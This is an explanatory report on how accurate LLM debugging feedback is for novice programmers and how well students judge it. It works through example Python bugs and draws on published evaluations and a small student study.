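# Can novice programmers tell when ChatGPT's debugging feedback is wrong? Accuracy and trust in student judgements

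## What a student has to judge when ChatGPT comments on code

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Debugging feedback is an account of what is wrong with a program, sometimes with corrected code. Students have always got it from teachers and teaching assistants, and since late 2022 many have also got it from OpenAI's ChatGPT or a competing service. These services run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and code from a written request. An LLM can produce a false diagnosis as fluently as a true one, so the recipient has to judge whether it is correct. This is hardest for novice programmers, meaning students in or just after a first programming course.

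The requests are often short. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) lists messages from undergraduates such as "what does this error mean?" and "i still get the same error". One student in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) described putting everything into ChatGPT with the words "Fix this", and 12 of the 19 students in that study took substantial shortcuts when debugging. (They were physics students writing simulations, so not quite the same group.)

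Much of the appeal of AI help is its convenience. Students in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) liked being able to ask "anytime and anywhere" and to clear up an error without waiting for an instructor or a classmate. Quality seems to matter less than one might guess. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), 224 cybersecurity students compared an AI tutor with human teaching assistants at finding bugs, and 113 of them rated the tutor worse. They most often praised its availability, and a few mentioned lower social barriers, such as not feeling judged. But students at several institutions, surveyed for *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), ranked AI behind online search and friends as a source of help.

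### One bug and two comments

Take a typical beginner's exercise. The program should compress a string by writing each character followed by the number of times it repeats in a row, so that AAABB becomes A3B2. Programmers call this run-length encoding, and a "run" is a stretch of identical characters. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, used the same exercise when they asked 11 first-year students in Barcelona whether ChatGPT's feedback was correct. The attempt below is an invented one, in Python:

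```python
def encode(text):
    result = ""
    count = 1
    for i in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[i] == text[i - 1]:
            count += 1
        else:
            result += text[i - 1] + str(count)
            count = 1
    return result
```

The variable `count` holds the length of the current run. Python numbers positions from 0, so the loop, which begins at position 1, starts with the second character. It compares each character with the one before it. If the two match, `count` goes up. If they differ, a run has just ended, so the program records the old character with its `count` and resets `count` to 1.

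Given AAABB, the function counts three As, writes A3 when it reaches the first B, and then counts two Bs. No different character follows the last B to make it write B2, so it returns only A3.

Suppose the student asks what is wrong and ChatGPT correctly replies, "Your loop writes a run only when the next character differs, so it never adds the last run. Append the final character and its count after the loop." Now suppose it replies instead, "Your counter starts at 1, so it counts the first character twice. Start it at 0."

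The comment about the counter is false. The loop skips the first character, so the counter has to start at 1 to include it. The comment is still plausible because counters in beginners' programs very often start at 0, the comment gives a reason, and the program really is broken. The feedback names a fault that the code does not have (an invented bug) and fails to name a real one (a missed bug). Running the program with the counter at 0 would expose the bad advice, but a student who only reads the comment has to reason it out.

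### Why checking the diagnosis is circular

A student can reject the counter comment by reading only if they know what `count` stands for when the loop begins. A student who is sure of that would have had a fair chance of spotting the missing last step alone. Checking a diagnosis therefore takes much of the same knowledge as making one, and asking for help is a sign that the student lacks some of it. Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, used real requests from an online beginners' course at Aalto University in Finland. They left the students' messages out of their prompts to the LLMs because the messages generally revealed little except that the student was struggling.

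*Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well novices find bugs unaided. The study showed 964 students in a first-year C course three short functions, some with a planted bug, and asked them to list any errors. Students named the bug 34.5% of the time on the faulty functions and were right 92.8% of the time on the correct ones. However, the study counted a blank answer as right on the correct functions, so a student who could see nothing wrong in any program would have got full marks on those. The study did not test how well students judge someone else's account of a bug.

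Checking a specific claim about a bug is usually easier than finding the bug, so students can sometimes judge a comment on a problem they couldn't solve themselves. A student who has overlooked a missing step for half an hour may see it immediately once told to look after the loop. This helps more with right comments than with wrong ones. A student who looks at `count = 1` will see nothing that contradicts the comment about the counter unless they also trace the loop.

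*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes LLM suggestions that look entirely reasonable but lead the programmer in a fruitless direction. Experts often suspected something was wrong, while novices were "at a serious risk of failure". The study also found that complete novices could benefit from the LLM when the bugs were simple.

### How researchers decide what is true

To study students' judgements, researchers need to know which feedback was right. They usually start with unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. For the exercise above, one unit test would call `encode("AAABB")` and expect `A3B2`. Many courses grade homework by running a set of these tests on every submission.

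Unit tests show whether a program works, but not always whether the feedback on it is correct. If a program passes a thorough set of tests and the feedback still reports a bug that makes it give wrong answers, the feedback is wrong. If the program fails, the tests alone cannot show whether the comment about the last run or the one about the counter is correct, because both report a bug. A researcher can follow the advice and run the tests again, but a program with two bugs will still fail after correct advice fixes one of them. A person then generally has to read the code and the comment.

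The tests can also be wrong about the program. Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, point out that whoever writes a test suite has to anticipate the mistakes students will make, and rarely finds out whether the tests were enough. Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024), in *Automating Autograding*, ran more than 25,000 student programs from a first course through two sets of tests, one written by the instructors and one by GPT-4, and examined the disagreements by hand. The instructors' tests had passed 14.6% of the faulty programs. Well over half of those came from a single exercise, reversing the digits of a number, where the instructors had not tried inputs like 0 or 1000. GPT-4's tests passed almost no faulty programs but rejected about 7% of the valid ones, mostly because they used inputs that the exercise had explicitly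 ruled out. The 14.6% figure may be an underestimate, because the researchers accepted the verdict whenever both sets of tests agreed and so did not count faults that both missed.

The run-length program has a trap of this kind. The obvious repair is to add `result += text[-1] + str(count)` after the loop. The program now handles AAABB correctly but crashes on an empty string, which has no last character. The crash is a bug only if the exercise allows empty strings, and whoever wrote the exercise may never have considered them.

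Relying on expert readers is also a problem, because experts disagree. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, had 28 people grade beginners' Java assignments in groups of four. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance; researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. For correctness, supposedly the least subjective criterion, the groups averaged 0.2. One assignment appeared twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same grades both times. Grading a whole assignment is more subjective than deciding whether one named bug exists, so agreement on debugging feedback is probably better than this. But a study that relies on a single reader still assumes, without checking, that other experts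 would agree.

There are ways around both problems, but they have drawbacks. MacNeil and colleagues planted the bugs themselves, so they knew the answer beforehand. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* used mathematical proof that a repaired program meets its specification, which requires a formal specification that beginners' exercises seldom have. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, had one OpenAI model grade 442 hints that another had written. This takes little effort, but it treats an LLM's opinion as the truth.

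Even when the bug is known, whoever grades the feedback has to decide how to score an answer that is only partly right. MacNeil and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the real bug, even if it also named bugs that didn't exist. A stricter rule would have marked that answer wrong.

### Four outcomes, and what one accuracy figure hides

Once the truth is settled, a student's verdict on a piece of feedback can turn out in four ways.

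| | Student judges the feedback right | Student judges the feedback wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback is right** (the last run is missing) | right acceptance | wrong rejection |
| **Feedback is wrong** (start the counter at 0) | wrong acceptance | right rejection |

A student who accepts wrong feedback changes a line that was fine and still has the original bug, while a student who rejects correct feedback keeps searching for the bug without that help.

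Research on AI advice in general uses similar schemes, though they vary. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records the answer a person gave before seeing the advice and whether they then changed it. This suits tasks where people have a first answer, but a student who asks ChatGPT what is wrong with their code often has none, so the table above needs only the student's judgement of the feedback.

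Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it mixes the two mistakes together. Imagine 20 comments, 16 right and 4 wrong. One student accepts all 20 and scores 16 out of 20, or 80%. Another catches all 4 wrong comments but also rejects 4 of the right ones, and scores 80% too. The first student has shown no ability to tell right from wrong feedback; the second has shown a good deal, along with too much suspicion. In symbols, if *p* is the share of feedback that is right, *a* the share of right feedback the student accepts and *r* the share of wrong feedback the student rejects, then

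accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

For a student who accepts everything, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0, so accuracy equals *p*, which reflects ChatGPT's performance rather than the student's judgement. If the same two students were given an even mix of right and wrong comments, the first student's accuracy would drop to 50% and the second's would rise to 87.5%, though neither had changed their habits. Blind acceptance therefore scores higher as the LLM improves.

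The problem is well known outside programming. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time. The person's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they override. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) add that accuracy can rise because people accept more correct advice or because they get better at telling it from incorrect advice, and that overall accuracy does not show which happened. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People followed the AI more when they were shown that its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, whether or not its advice was right.

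### Trust, reliance and calibration

A student's verdict on one comment also differs from their trust in ChatGPT, which is the belief that its feedback is likely to be right. Reliance is acting on the feedback, whatever the student believes about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction between an attitude and an observable behaviour, and notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. For example, a student with ten minutes to the deadline may doubt the counter comment and paste in the change anyway.

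In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) complain that software researchers often treat the rate at which programmers accept AI-written code as a measure of trust. They point out that many professional developers use AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of inferring behaviour from judgements. A questionnaire that asks students whether feedback is correct records their judgement, but not what they would have done with the code.

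Calibration is how closely trust or confidence follows the real chance of being right. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, where people act on wrong advice, and too little leads to under-reliance, where they ignore good advice. If a student feels 80% sure of every comment from a system that is right 80% of the time, their confidence matches its accuracy on average, but they still can't tell which comments are right.

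Another problem is that measuring calibration requires someone who knows which outputs are correct. Benk and Sokol (2026) raise this about decisions in general in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. For small programming exercises, researchers come fairly close to knowing this because they have a model solution and a set of tests. Students usually don't have the solution, and they usually don't have the tests either unless they are using an automatic grader.

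### "False positive" means opposite things

The term "false positive" means different things in different studies. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that an automatic grader marks as right. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez use it in nearly the same way, for faulty code that ChatGPT judges correct. Hellas and colleagues use it for the reverse, a reported problem that the code does not have. The difference depends on whether each group treats a correct program or a bug as the "positive" finding. Heickal and Lan instead use the term for a test case, written by an LLM to expose a student's mistake, that the reference solution also fails.

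A grader or tutor gives a false approval when it marks a wrong answer as right, and a false alarm when it marks a right answer or program as wrong. Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are instead mistakes by the student.

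## How debugging feedback goes wrong, and how often

The false comment about the counter described a nonexistent bug and omitted a real one. Other errors are harder to spot because part of the feedback is true.

### The kinds of error

An invented bug is often one that would be real in another context. The function below averages a list of numbers, and the exercise specifies that the list is never empty.

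```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

In Python 3, a function that uses `/` to average 1 and 2 correctly returns 1.5. An LLM might still flag a bug, on the grounds that `/` drops the remainder and gives 1, as it did with whole numbers in Python 2.

A missed bug can look like good news. Suppose an LLM calls this function correct:

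```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

It works on any list that contains a positive number, but it returns 0 for a list of −5 and −2. A student who tries it on a few ordinary lists will agree with the LLM.

Feedback can also describe a real symptom and give the wrong cause. The run-length program leaves out the last run, and its loop starts like this:

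```python
for i in range(1, len(text)):
```

An LLM might wrongly attribute the missing last run to the range stopping before the last character, and suggest `len(text) + 1`. The explanation is convincing because Python's `range` does leave out its end value. But the last position in a five-character string is 4, so the loop already reaches it, and the suggested change crashes the program. *PyMETA* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a learner's leap-year program could not run because one colon was a full-width character, which Python does not accept. An older LLM attributed the problem to the order of the conditions, although their order was correct.

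Sometimes the diagnosis is right and the fix is wrong. An LLM could correctly say that the run-length program never writes the last run, and offer this line to put after the loop:

```python
result += text[i] + str(count)
```

The input AAABB now gives A3B2. But with the single letter A, the loop never runs, so `i` never gets a value and the program crashes. The student has seen the advice work, so they have little reason to test it again.

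Some tools give a test case instead of an explanation, and the LLM can get the expected output wrong:

```python
encode("AABA")   # expected: A3B1
```

The correct output is A2B1A1, because the exercise counts runs and the last A starts a new one. The student's faulty program returns A2B1, so it fails this test, but a correct program would fail it too. Anyone who trusts the test will start counting each letter's total across the whole string.

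Finally, an LLM may present a remark about style as a fault. Tang and colleagues give this example from a learner:

```python
def get_discount(param):
    if param < 140:
        return '0'
    else:
        return'100'
```

The function returns text when it should return numbers. An older LLM called this bug a syntax error, citing the missing space after the second `return` and the name of the parameter, neither of which causes an error in Python.

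One piece of feedback can contain several of these errors alongside a correct diagnosis. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports an evaluation in which two experienced instructors checked 30 LLM explanations of faulty programs from an introductory programming course. Twenty-eight (93%) named at least one real error, but only 10 (33%) were free of inaccuracies and omissions, so the accuracy rate depends on which standard is used.

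Whether a remark is an error can also depend on the course. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) let students in an online web-development course vote on feedback from GPT-4o. They read the feedback behind all 31 "Poor" votes and sometimes found more than one problem. In 12 cases GPT-4o suggested a fix for an older version of the technology, and in 12 cases it marked as a problem something that was done the same way in the course's own examples. It found nothing wrong with a failing program in 7 cases, and in 4 it named the wrong issue and missed the real one. In 3 cases the feedback was right, and the student later used it. These counts are not error rates, because students voted on very few messages, mostly in the part of the course that taught technology newer than GPT-4o's training data.

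### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on five exam problems

The Barcelona evaluation tested two OpenAI models that are long out of date, but it separates the kinds of error better than most later work. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez took 514 solutions that first-year students submitted for five exam problems. For each solution, the model received the problem, the unit tests and three worked examples of feedback. It had to describe the code step by step, say whether the function was correct, list the main issues if it was not, and write a corrected version.

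Each pair of figures in the table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo first and GPT-4 Turbo second. The verdict column covers all submissions. The next two columns cover only programs that failed the tests, and the last covers only feedback that raised an issue irrelevant to passing the tests.

| Problem | Submissions (failing) | Right verdict | Named a real fault | Raised an irrelevant issue | Of those, named an invented bug |
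|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated palindromes | 118 (59) | 68% / 86% | 37% / 88% | 12% / 53% | 86% / 61% |
| Run-length encoding | 116 (60) | 77% / 85% | 57% / 88% | 30% / 52% | 88% / 39% |
| Counting ones in a sorted list | 94 (40) | 54% / 62% | 75% / 68% | 40% / 48% | 94% / 79% |
| Rearranging a list in place | 92 (45) | 52% / 62% | 75% / 96% | 36% / 51% | 88% / 65% |
| Pairs with a given sum | 94 (34) | 61% / 79% | 77% / 91% | 27% / 45% | 67% / 93% |

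The last column is easy to misread. It seems to show that GPT-4 Turbo invented fewer bugs than GPT-3.5 Turbo on most problems. But GPT-4 Turbo raised irrelevant issues more often, so the percentages in its column apply to more feedback. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all failing programs for which the feedback named an invented bug. For GPT-4 Turbo this comes to between 20% and about 42%, depending on the problem, and to roughly a third overall. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it is about a quarter. (The authors describe GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure in the last column as "around a half", which does not match their own table.)

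GPT-4 Turbo, the better model, found more of the real bugs but also invented slightly more. The percentages imply that it recognised 217 of the 238 failing programs as faulty and named a real fault in 206 of them. About 75 answers contained an invented bug, so at least 64 of those must also have named a real fault. A student who confirms the first bug in such an answer has some reason to believe the next one, which may be false.

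Both models did much worse on correct programs, which the columns on faults leave out. GPT-4 Turbo rejected about 37% of the 276 programs that passed the tests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 46%. On the problem of rearranging a list in place, GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 12 of 47 correct programs. It also recognised every failing program there, as would be expected of a model that calls nearly every program wrong. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez attribute the weak results on this problem and the counting-ones problem to difficulty, since many students had solved them with recursion (functions that call themselves). They argue that false alarms matter less because students mostly need help with faulty code. That seems fair for a student whose program has just failed a test, but less so for someone who has no tests and wants to know whether the program works.

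The corrected versions were better than the explanations. On every problem, at least 94% of GPT-4 Turbo's corrected versions passed the tests, against 73% to 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a working correction did not guarantee a true explanation. The researchers checked this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that, on four of the five problems, feedback named a real fault more often when the corrected version failed than when it passed. That difference may be noise, because some problems had very few failed corrections. The 11 Barcelona students had only GPT-4 Turbo's explanations to judge.

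### Hints and test cases in a 2025 classroom

Heickal and Lan studied feedback as students used it in an introductory Python course at a US research university in autumn 2025. Their dataset, PROGFEED, contains 6,693 submissions from 215 students on 43 problems in 17 weekly labs. Students could submit as often as they liked and always saw which of the instructors' tests they had passed. After a failed submission, the system randomly assigned them no AI feedback, a short written hint, or a test case that was supposed to make their program fail.

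OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini generated all the feedback. The researchers picked this small model to limit the cost of serving a large class. Its input was the problem and the student's code. The prompt for hints called for a brief explanation of why the code was failing, limited to one important issue, with no code changes or test cases.

GPT-4.1 judged 442 of the hints and labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague, 2.0% incorrect and none harmful. The vague hints gave general debugging advice that did not refer to the student's code, and the nine incorrect ones attributed the bug to the wrong part of the program.

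The 2.0% figure probably underestimates how often such feedback is wrong. If the LLM judge misreads a program in the same way as the model that wrote the hint, it will approve the mistake. Each hint also received a single label, so a mostly sound hint with a false detail could still count as helpful. The prompt made the task easier by telling gpt-4o-mini, truthfully, that the code was failing and by asking for only one issue. Programs that passed the instructors' tests got no feedback, so false alarms on them could not occur.

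The test cases did much worse. Only 66% were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and the reference solution passed. On another 24%, the reference solution failed too, so the expected output was wrong or the exercise did not allow the input. The remaining 10% revealed no problem with the student's program. These figures come from running the code, so they are more reliable than the 2.0%. Part of the gap between hints and test cases may come from how the researchers checked them, but the tasks also differ. A hint can be roughly right, whereas a test case requires the LLM to work out the exact output of a correct program, and one wrong character makes it invalid.

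Students who received hints were more likely to solve the problem eventually than those who received no AI feedback (odds ratio about 2.33, p = 0.004). If 80% of students would solve a problem without a hint, this ratio corresponds to about 90% with one. Heickal and Lan describe students with hints as more than twice as likely to succeed, which treats odds as probabilities. At any given attempt, students with hints were also about 9% more likely to reach a correct solution. Test cases had no clear association with eventual success, and students who received them were, if anything, slightly slower to succeed. Even valid test cases were not associated with fewer further submissions. The researchers suspect that beginners do not know how to use a counterexample, even a correct one.

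These results are associations, despite the random assignment. The system gave feedback only after failures, so whether students received any depended partly on how they were doing. A student who fails ten times has more chances of getting a hint than one who solves the problem on the second attempt. Students who keep trying may also differ from those who stop in ways that affect whether they succeed. The short-term results call for some caution too, because the differences between groups were not significant. The next submission passed more tests in 34.5% of cases after a hint, 32.7% after a test case and 31.4% after no AI feedback. The study did not compare students who got correct hints with students who got wrong ones.

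### Current models on faulty and correct programs

The best evidence on newer models comes from two kinds of test, each with a limitation. The first uses real learners' code, but the LLM only has to give a label. The second grades whole explanations and fixes, but for programs with planted bugs.

Tang and colleagues used Python submissions from learners, ranging from beginners to more advanced students, at a non-profit that teaches software engineering to Chinese-speaking women. They gave each LLM the problem, a reference answer and the learner's program, and asked it to choose one of 14 labels: no error, logic error (the program runs but gives wrong results), or one of 12 for crashes and code that cannot run. On 4,865 submissions, GPT-3.5 chose the right label 40.3% of the time and GPT-4o 71.5%. The four newest models scored between 91.3% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 93.8% (GPT-5.5). Three of them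 finished training after the dataset became public, so their training data may include some of it.

Feedback can label an error correctly and still be wrong about what the error is. On the run-length program, "logic error" is the correct label for both the true comment and the false one. On the other hand, some answers that count as wrong are defensible. In one program, Python stopped when it tried to read input that did not exist, and all four new models named a different mistake on the same line. That mistake was real and would have appeared once the input problem was fixed.

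Most of the new models' remaining errors came from mixing up correct programs and programs with logic errors, the same weakness as in Barcelona. Among the older models, GPT-4o recognised 85.6% of correct programs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.2%, so they wrongly reported errors in about one in seven and one in six, respectively. There is no matching figure for the newest four models.

LLMs invent more problems when they are asked to list several. Tang and colleagues had experts repair 97 submissions step by step to find every error, and the experts found no logic error in 45 of them. When the new models could give only one label, none chose "logic error" for any of the 45. When they could give several, they added that label to between 47% and 58% of those submissions, usually after a different error. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases,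 so these rates would not hold for ordinary homework.

Asking for an explanation and a fix has a similar effect when the program is correct. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), by Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen, describes this as over-correction, where an LLM asked to explain and fix code tends to treat it as defective. Their larger follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

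Those averages come from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), which repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The programs were short Python and Java functions, 424 of them correct and 612 with a bug. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs under either prompt.

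Some of these false alarms were justified. Farrag found that 79 of the programs labelled correct failed on some valid input, and the LLMs had often identified the defect. With the labels corrected, the false-alarm rates fell to 3.7% for verdicts and 5.9% for explanations with fixes. These rates may be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that the models had rejected. Stronger models also raised fewer false alarms. Before the correction, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the programs labelled correct under the longer prompt, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%.

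When the models recognised that a program was buggy, their feedback was usually very good. LLM judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. Of the fixes, 93.1% passed the tests, but the rate was only 85.1% where the tests were most thorough, so models in 2026 still sometimes diagnose a bug correctly and give a wrong fix. The models also suggested fixes for programs that were already correct. After Farrag removed the programs that turned out to be defective, 28.9% of these needless fixes failed the tests or did not run. A student who believes a false alarm and pastes in the new code may therefore break a working program.

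LLMs could well do worse on real beginners' code, which is messier than a short function with one planted bug. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested how well LLMs find the faulty line in programs from online programming platforms. Models built to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o3, did best. Accuracy fell as the problems got harder in two of the three collections of programs, but the top models stayed accurate in the third.

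### Where errors remain

Models have improved a lot since the Barcelona evaluation, and a student who asks a current model what is wrong with a short program will now usually get a correct answer. Instructors also make mistakes. In the course described in *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026), students could ask an instructor when an AI hint had not helped, and the instructors' feedback was incorrect or insufficient about half the time. These were presumably the harder cases, so the figure does not show that instructors are worse than LLMs.

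How much the remaining false alarms matter to students depends on how many of the submitted programs have bugs. At Farrag's corrected rates for explanations with fixes, if 10 of 100 programs have a bug, the LLM flags about 10 faulty programs and 5 correct ones, so about a third of its bug reports are false alarms. If 90 of the 100 have a bug, as might happen when students ask only after a failed test, fewer than 1 in 100 bug reports are false alarms, even though the model's error rates are the same. Students who have a good set of tests would avoid most of these false alarms by running them before asking. Without that check, asking the LLM to "fix this" is risky because the request assumes the program has a bug.

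Some errors also come from missing information, which a better model cannot always make up for. An LLM that has not seen the course materials has no information about whether the course uses a newer version of a library or accepts a certain shortcut. In one exercise from Tang and colleagues, a learner's program picked the wrong character from a word. All four new models classified this as a logic error, which was correct for the example in the exercise, but the program crashed on a hidden test that used a five-letter word.

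Students also do not always get the best model. The PROGFEED course used gpt-4o-mini in late 2025 because it was cheap, although stronger models were available. A lower error rate makes it more reasonable to believe the feedback, but it does not make a particular false comment easier to recognise.

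## How accurately students separate right feedback from wrong

Researchers can directly test whether novices recognise false feedback by showing them feedback that an expert has already checked and asking whether it is correct. Such a test is easy to design, but only one on novices appears to have been published for debugging feedback. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez ran this very small test alongside their evaluation of the two OpenAI models. The larger related studies asked people to judge something else or did not ask for a judgement at all.

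### Four notebooks in Barcelona

The participants were 11 volunteers, eight men and three women, from the first-year computer science course that had supplied the exam programs. After a meeting to explain the study, the researchers sent them four Python notebooks, which combine text with runnable code. Each notebook contained a student's attempt at an exam problem and GPT-4 Turbo's account of what was wrong with it. The volunteers knew the code might contain no errors. The researchers had them work alone with no time limit, to mimic the conditions of a student practising at home.

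Each notebook came with three questions. The first was whether the feedback was correct, meaning that it identified real errors in the code. Students who said yes then rated from 1 to 5 how useful it was for correcting those errors. The third question was what had led them to their verdict. Some students did not return all four notebooks, so the researchers received 40 questionnaires instead of 44.

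Two notebooks used the run-length exercise. The other two used a palindrome exercise, in which the program has to return True if any rotation of the input string reads the same in both directions. Each rotation moves the last character to the front. AAB passes because two rotations turn it into ABA.

| Notebook | The program | GPT-4 Turbo's feedback | Students who called the feedback correct | Students who were right | Mean usefulness |
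|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes A | Faulty | Right | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 4.4 |
| Palindromes B | Faulty | Wrong: missed the real errors and named invented ones | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Run-length A | Faulty | Counted as right: named some of the errors | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Run-length B | Correct | Wrong: named invented bugs | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3.7 |

Every student got it right on a very simple program with a single bug, and that simplicity may be why. Students did worst on the program that worked. GPT-4 Turbo reported errors in it, and six of the ten students agreed. They had the code in a notebook and no time limit, so they could have run it on a few strings and seen it give the right answers.

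Those six students also rated the feedback 3.7 out of 5 on average for how much it helped them correct errors, although the errors did not exist. The three who believed the false diagnosis in Palindromes B gave it 4.0. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez write that usefulness was higher for the correct feedback on both problems, but their table shows this only for the palindromes. On the run-length exercise, the wrong feedback scored higher. Across all four notebooks, students who accepted wrong feedback rated it about 3.8 on average, and those who accepted correct feedback rated it about 4.0. With so few ratings, the two averages are practically the same, so usefulness ratings in this study were a poor guide to whether the feedback was correct.

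### Adding the answers together

The published results are separate for each notebook. Adding the counts gives overall results, with rough 95% Wilson confidence intervals that assume every answer is independent.

| | Right judgements | Share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On right feedback | 16 of 21 | 76% | 55% to 89% |
| On wrong feedback | 10 of 19 | 53% | 32% to 73% |
| Overall | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50% to 78% |

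A student who called all the feedback correct would have been right on 21 of the 40, or 53%. The volunteers did somewhat better than that overall, but on wrong feedback they did about as well as chance.

The intervals are wide but probably still too narrow, because the 40 answers came from only 11 people, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. A student's programming skill and testing habits, for example, are likely to affect their accuracy on several notebooks. Another answer from the same student therefore adds less information than an answer from a new one. If the correlation between one student's answers were 0.3, the 40 answers would carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the interval for overall accuracy would widen to 44–81%. The true correlation is unknown because the published counts do not show which answers came from the same student.

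Students accepted 76% of the right feedback and 47% of the wrong feedback, but this is weak evidence that they could tell the two apart. Even if all the answers were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.10). The difference also comes almost entirely from one notebook, Palindromes A. Without it, students accepted 5 of 10 pieces of right feedback (50%) and 9 of 19 pieces of wrong feedback (47%).

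### Separating ability from a habit of saying yes

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures how well students tell right comments from wrong ones and how readily they judge a comment to be right.

In the theory, every comment gives the student an impression of being correct, which varies in strength. Right comments give a stronger impression on average, and the student accepts any comment whose impression exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions from right and wrong comments follow two bell curves with the same spread. Distances are measured in units of their shared standard deviation.

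Put the average wrong comment at 0. Students accepted 47.4% of the wrong comments, slightly under half, so their threshold must be slightly above 0. The normal distribution puts it at 0.07. They accepted 76.2% of the right comments, so the average right comment must be above the threshold, and the same distribution puts it 0.71 above. The distance between the average wrong comment and the average right one is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

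d′ = 0.07 + 0.71 = 0.78

A d′ of 0 would mean that students could not tell right comments from wrong ones. With a d′ of 0.78, a student shown one of each side by side would pick the right one about 71% of the time. The uncertainty is again large, with a rough 95% interval of 0 to 1.6.

The threshold shows how readily students accept feedback. A student with no leaning either way would put it halfway between the two averages, at 0.39. The Barcelona students' threshold was 0.32 lower, so they leaned slightly towards accepting feedback. This analysis treats the 11 students as one typical student, but a few careful testers and several guessers could produce the same totals.

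Blindly accepting all feedback becomes more accurate as the LLM improves. At these acceptance rates, it is more accurate than the students' judgement once more than about 69% of the feedback is right. If 80% were right, the students would judge only about 71% of the comments correctly, and nearly two thirds of the comments they rejected would be right.

That doesn't justify believing every comment, because accepting a wrong one may do more harm than rejecting a right one. But it does mean that telling students to be more suspicious could easily make their judgements worse overall, unless they also get better at spotting the wrong comments.

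### Weaknesses of the Barcelona test

The result for Run-length A is hard to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo found only some of the program's several errors. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez counted this feedback as correct because, in their experience, a teacher and a student usually improve a program step by step, so a useful comment need not list every error. That standard is sensible, but a student who noticed a missed error might reasonably have answered "no" to mean that the feedback was incomplete.

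If all five students who said no meant this, the volunteers recognised every piece of right feedback, and their overall accuracy rises from 65% to 78%. The students' explanations might show what they meant, but the study only summarises them. Students accepted 9 of the 19 pieces of wrong feedback, regardless of how their answers on Run-length A are interpreted.

A bigger problem is that each situation had only one notebook. Having ten students judge the same comment shows how convincing that comment is, but another false comment might have fooled all of them or none. Adding more students would not have fixed this, because the study had too few comments.

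The four notebooks also leave out some common situations. GPT-4 Turbo never called a faulty program correct in them, so the study cannot show how often students believe false reassurance. None of the feedback mixed true and false statements, though some students judged it partly right and partly wrong. In the larger evaluation, however, most of GPT-4 Turbo's answers with an invented bug also named a real one. Mixed feedback may be harder to judge, and a yes-or-no question would not suit it.

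The volunteers may also have been atypical, since students who volunteer for such a study are plausibly keener than their classmates and perhaps better at programming. Both exercises came from exams in their own course, so some may have seen the problems before. They also judged other people's programs, whereas students who ask about their own code know what each line was meant to do but may still have the misconception that caused the bug.

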